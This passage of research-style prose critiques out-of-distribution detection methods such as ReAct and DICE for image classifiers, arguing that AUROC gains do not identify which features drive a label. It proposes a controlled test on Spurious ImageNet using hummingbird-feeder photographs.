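A detector can use any difference between known and unknown images, even one unrelated to the label, but an explanation has to identify what produced the label on a particular image. Capping, pruning and ranking treat neurons according to how strongly they activate, so even a large gain in AUROC doesn't show which feature produced the label.

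The test images limit the conclusions further. The main tests of ReAct, DICE, ASH, RAS, DAVIS and Catalyst use images of species, scenes, textures, digits, house numbers and assorted unknown objects. The researchers did not choose these images to show the usual surroundings of a class without its object, as the feeder photograph does. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found objects of ImageNet classes in many of the Places images they inspected, so some test images may not be out-of-class, and the tests would wrongly count rejecting them as correct.

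Applying ReAct to Spurious ImageNet would be a more direct test, because every photograph in that dataset shows a misleading feature without the class object, such as a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird. If unusually strong activations cause the wrong labels, capping them with ReAct should lower the hummingbird scores of the feeder photographs much more than those of photographs of real hummingbirds. If feeders activate their neurons no more strongly than they do in the training photographs, the cap should affect both groups about equally.

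Researchers would also need to record whether the label changes, and compare the edit with a control that lowers other neurons' contributions to the same logit by the same total amount. If both edits removed the label "hummingbird" equally often, the size of the reduction would explain the result, rather than the choice of neurons. Neuhaus and colleagues' small check of SpuFix recorded whether the label changed but had no such control.
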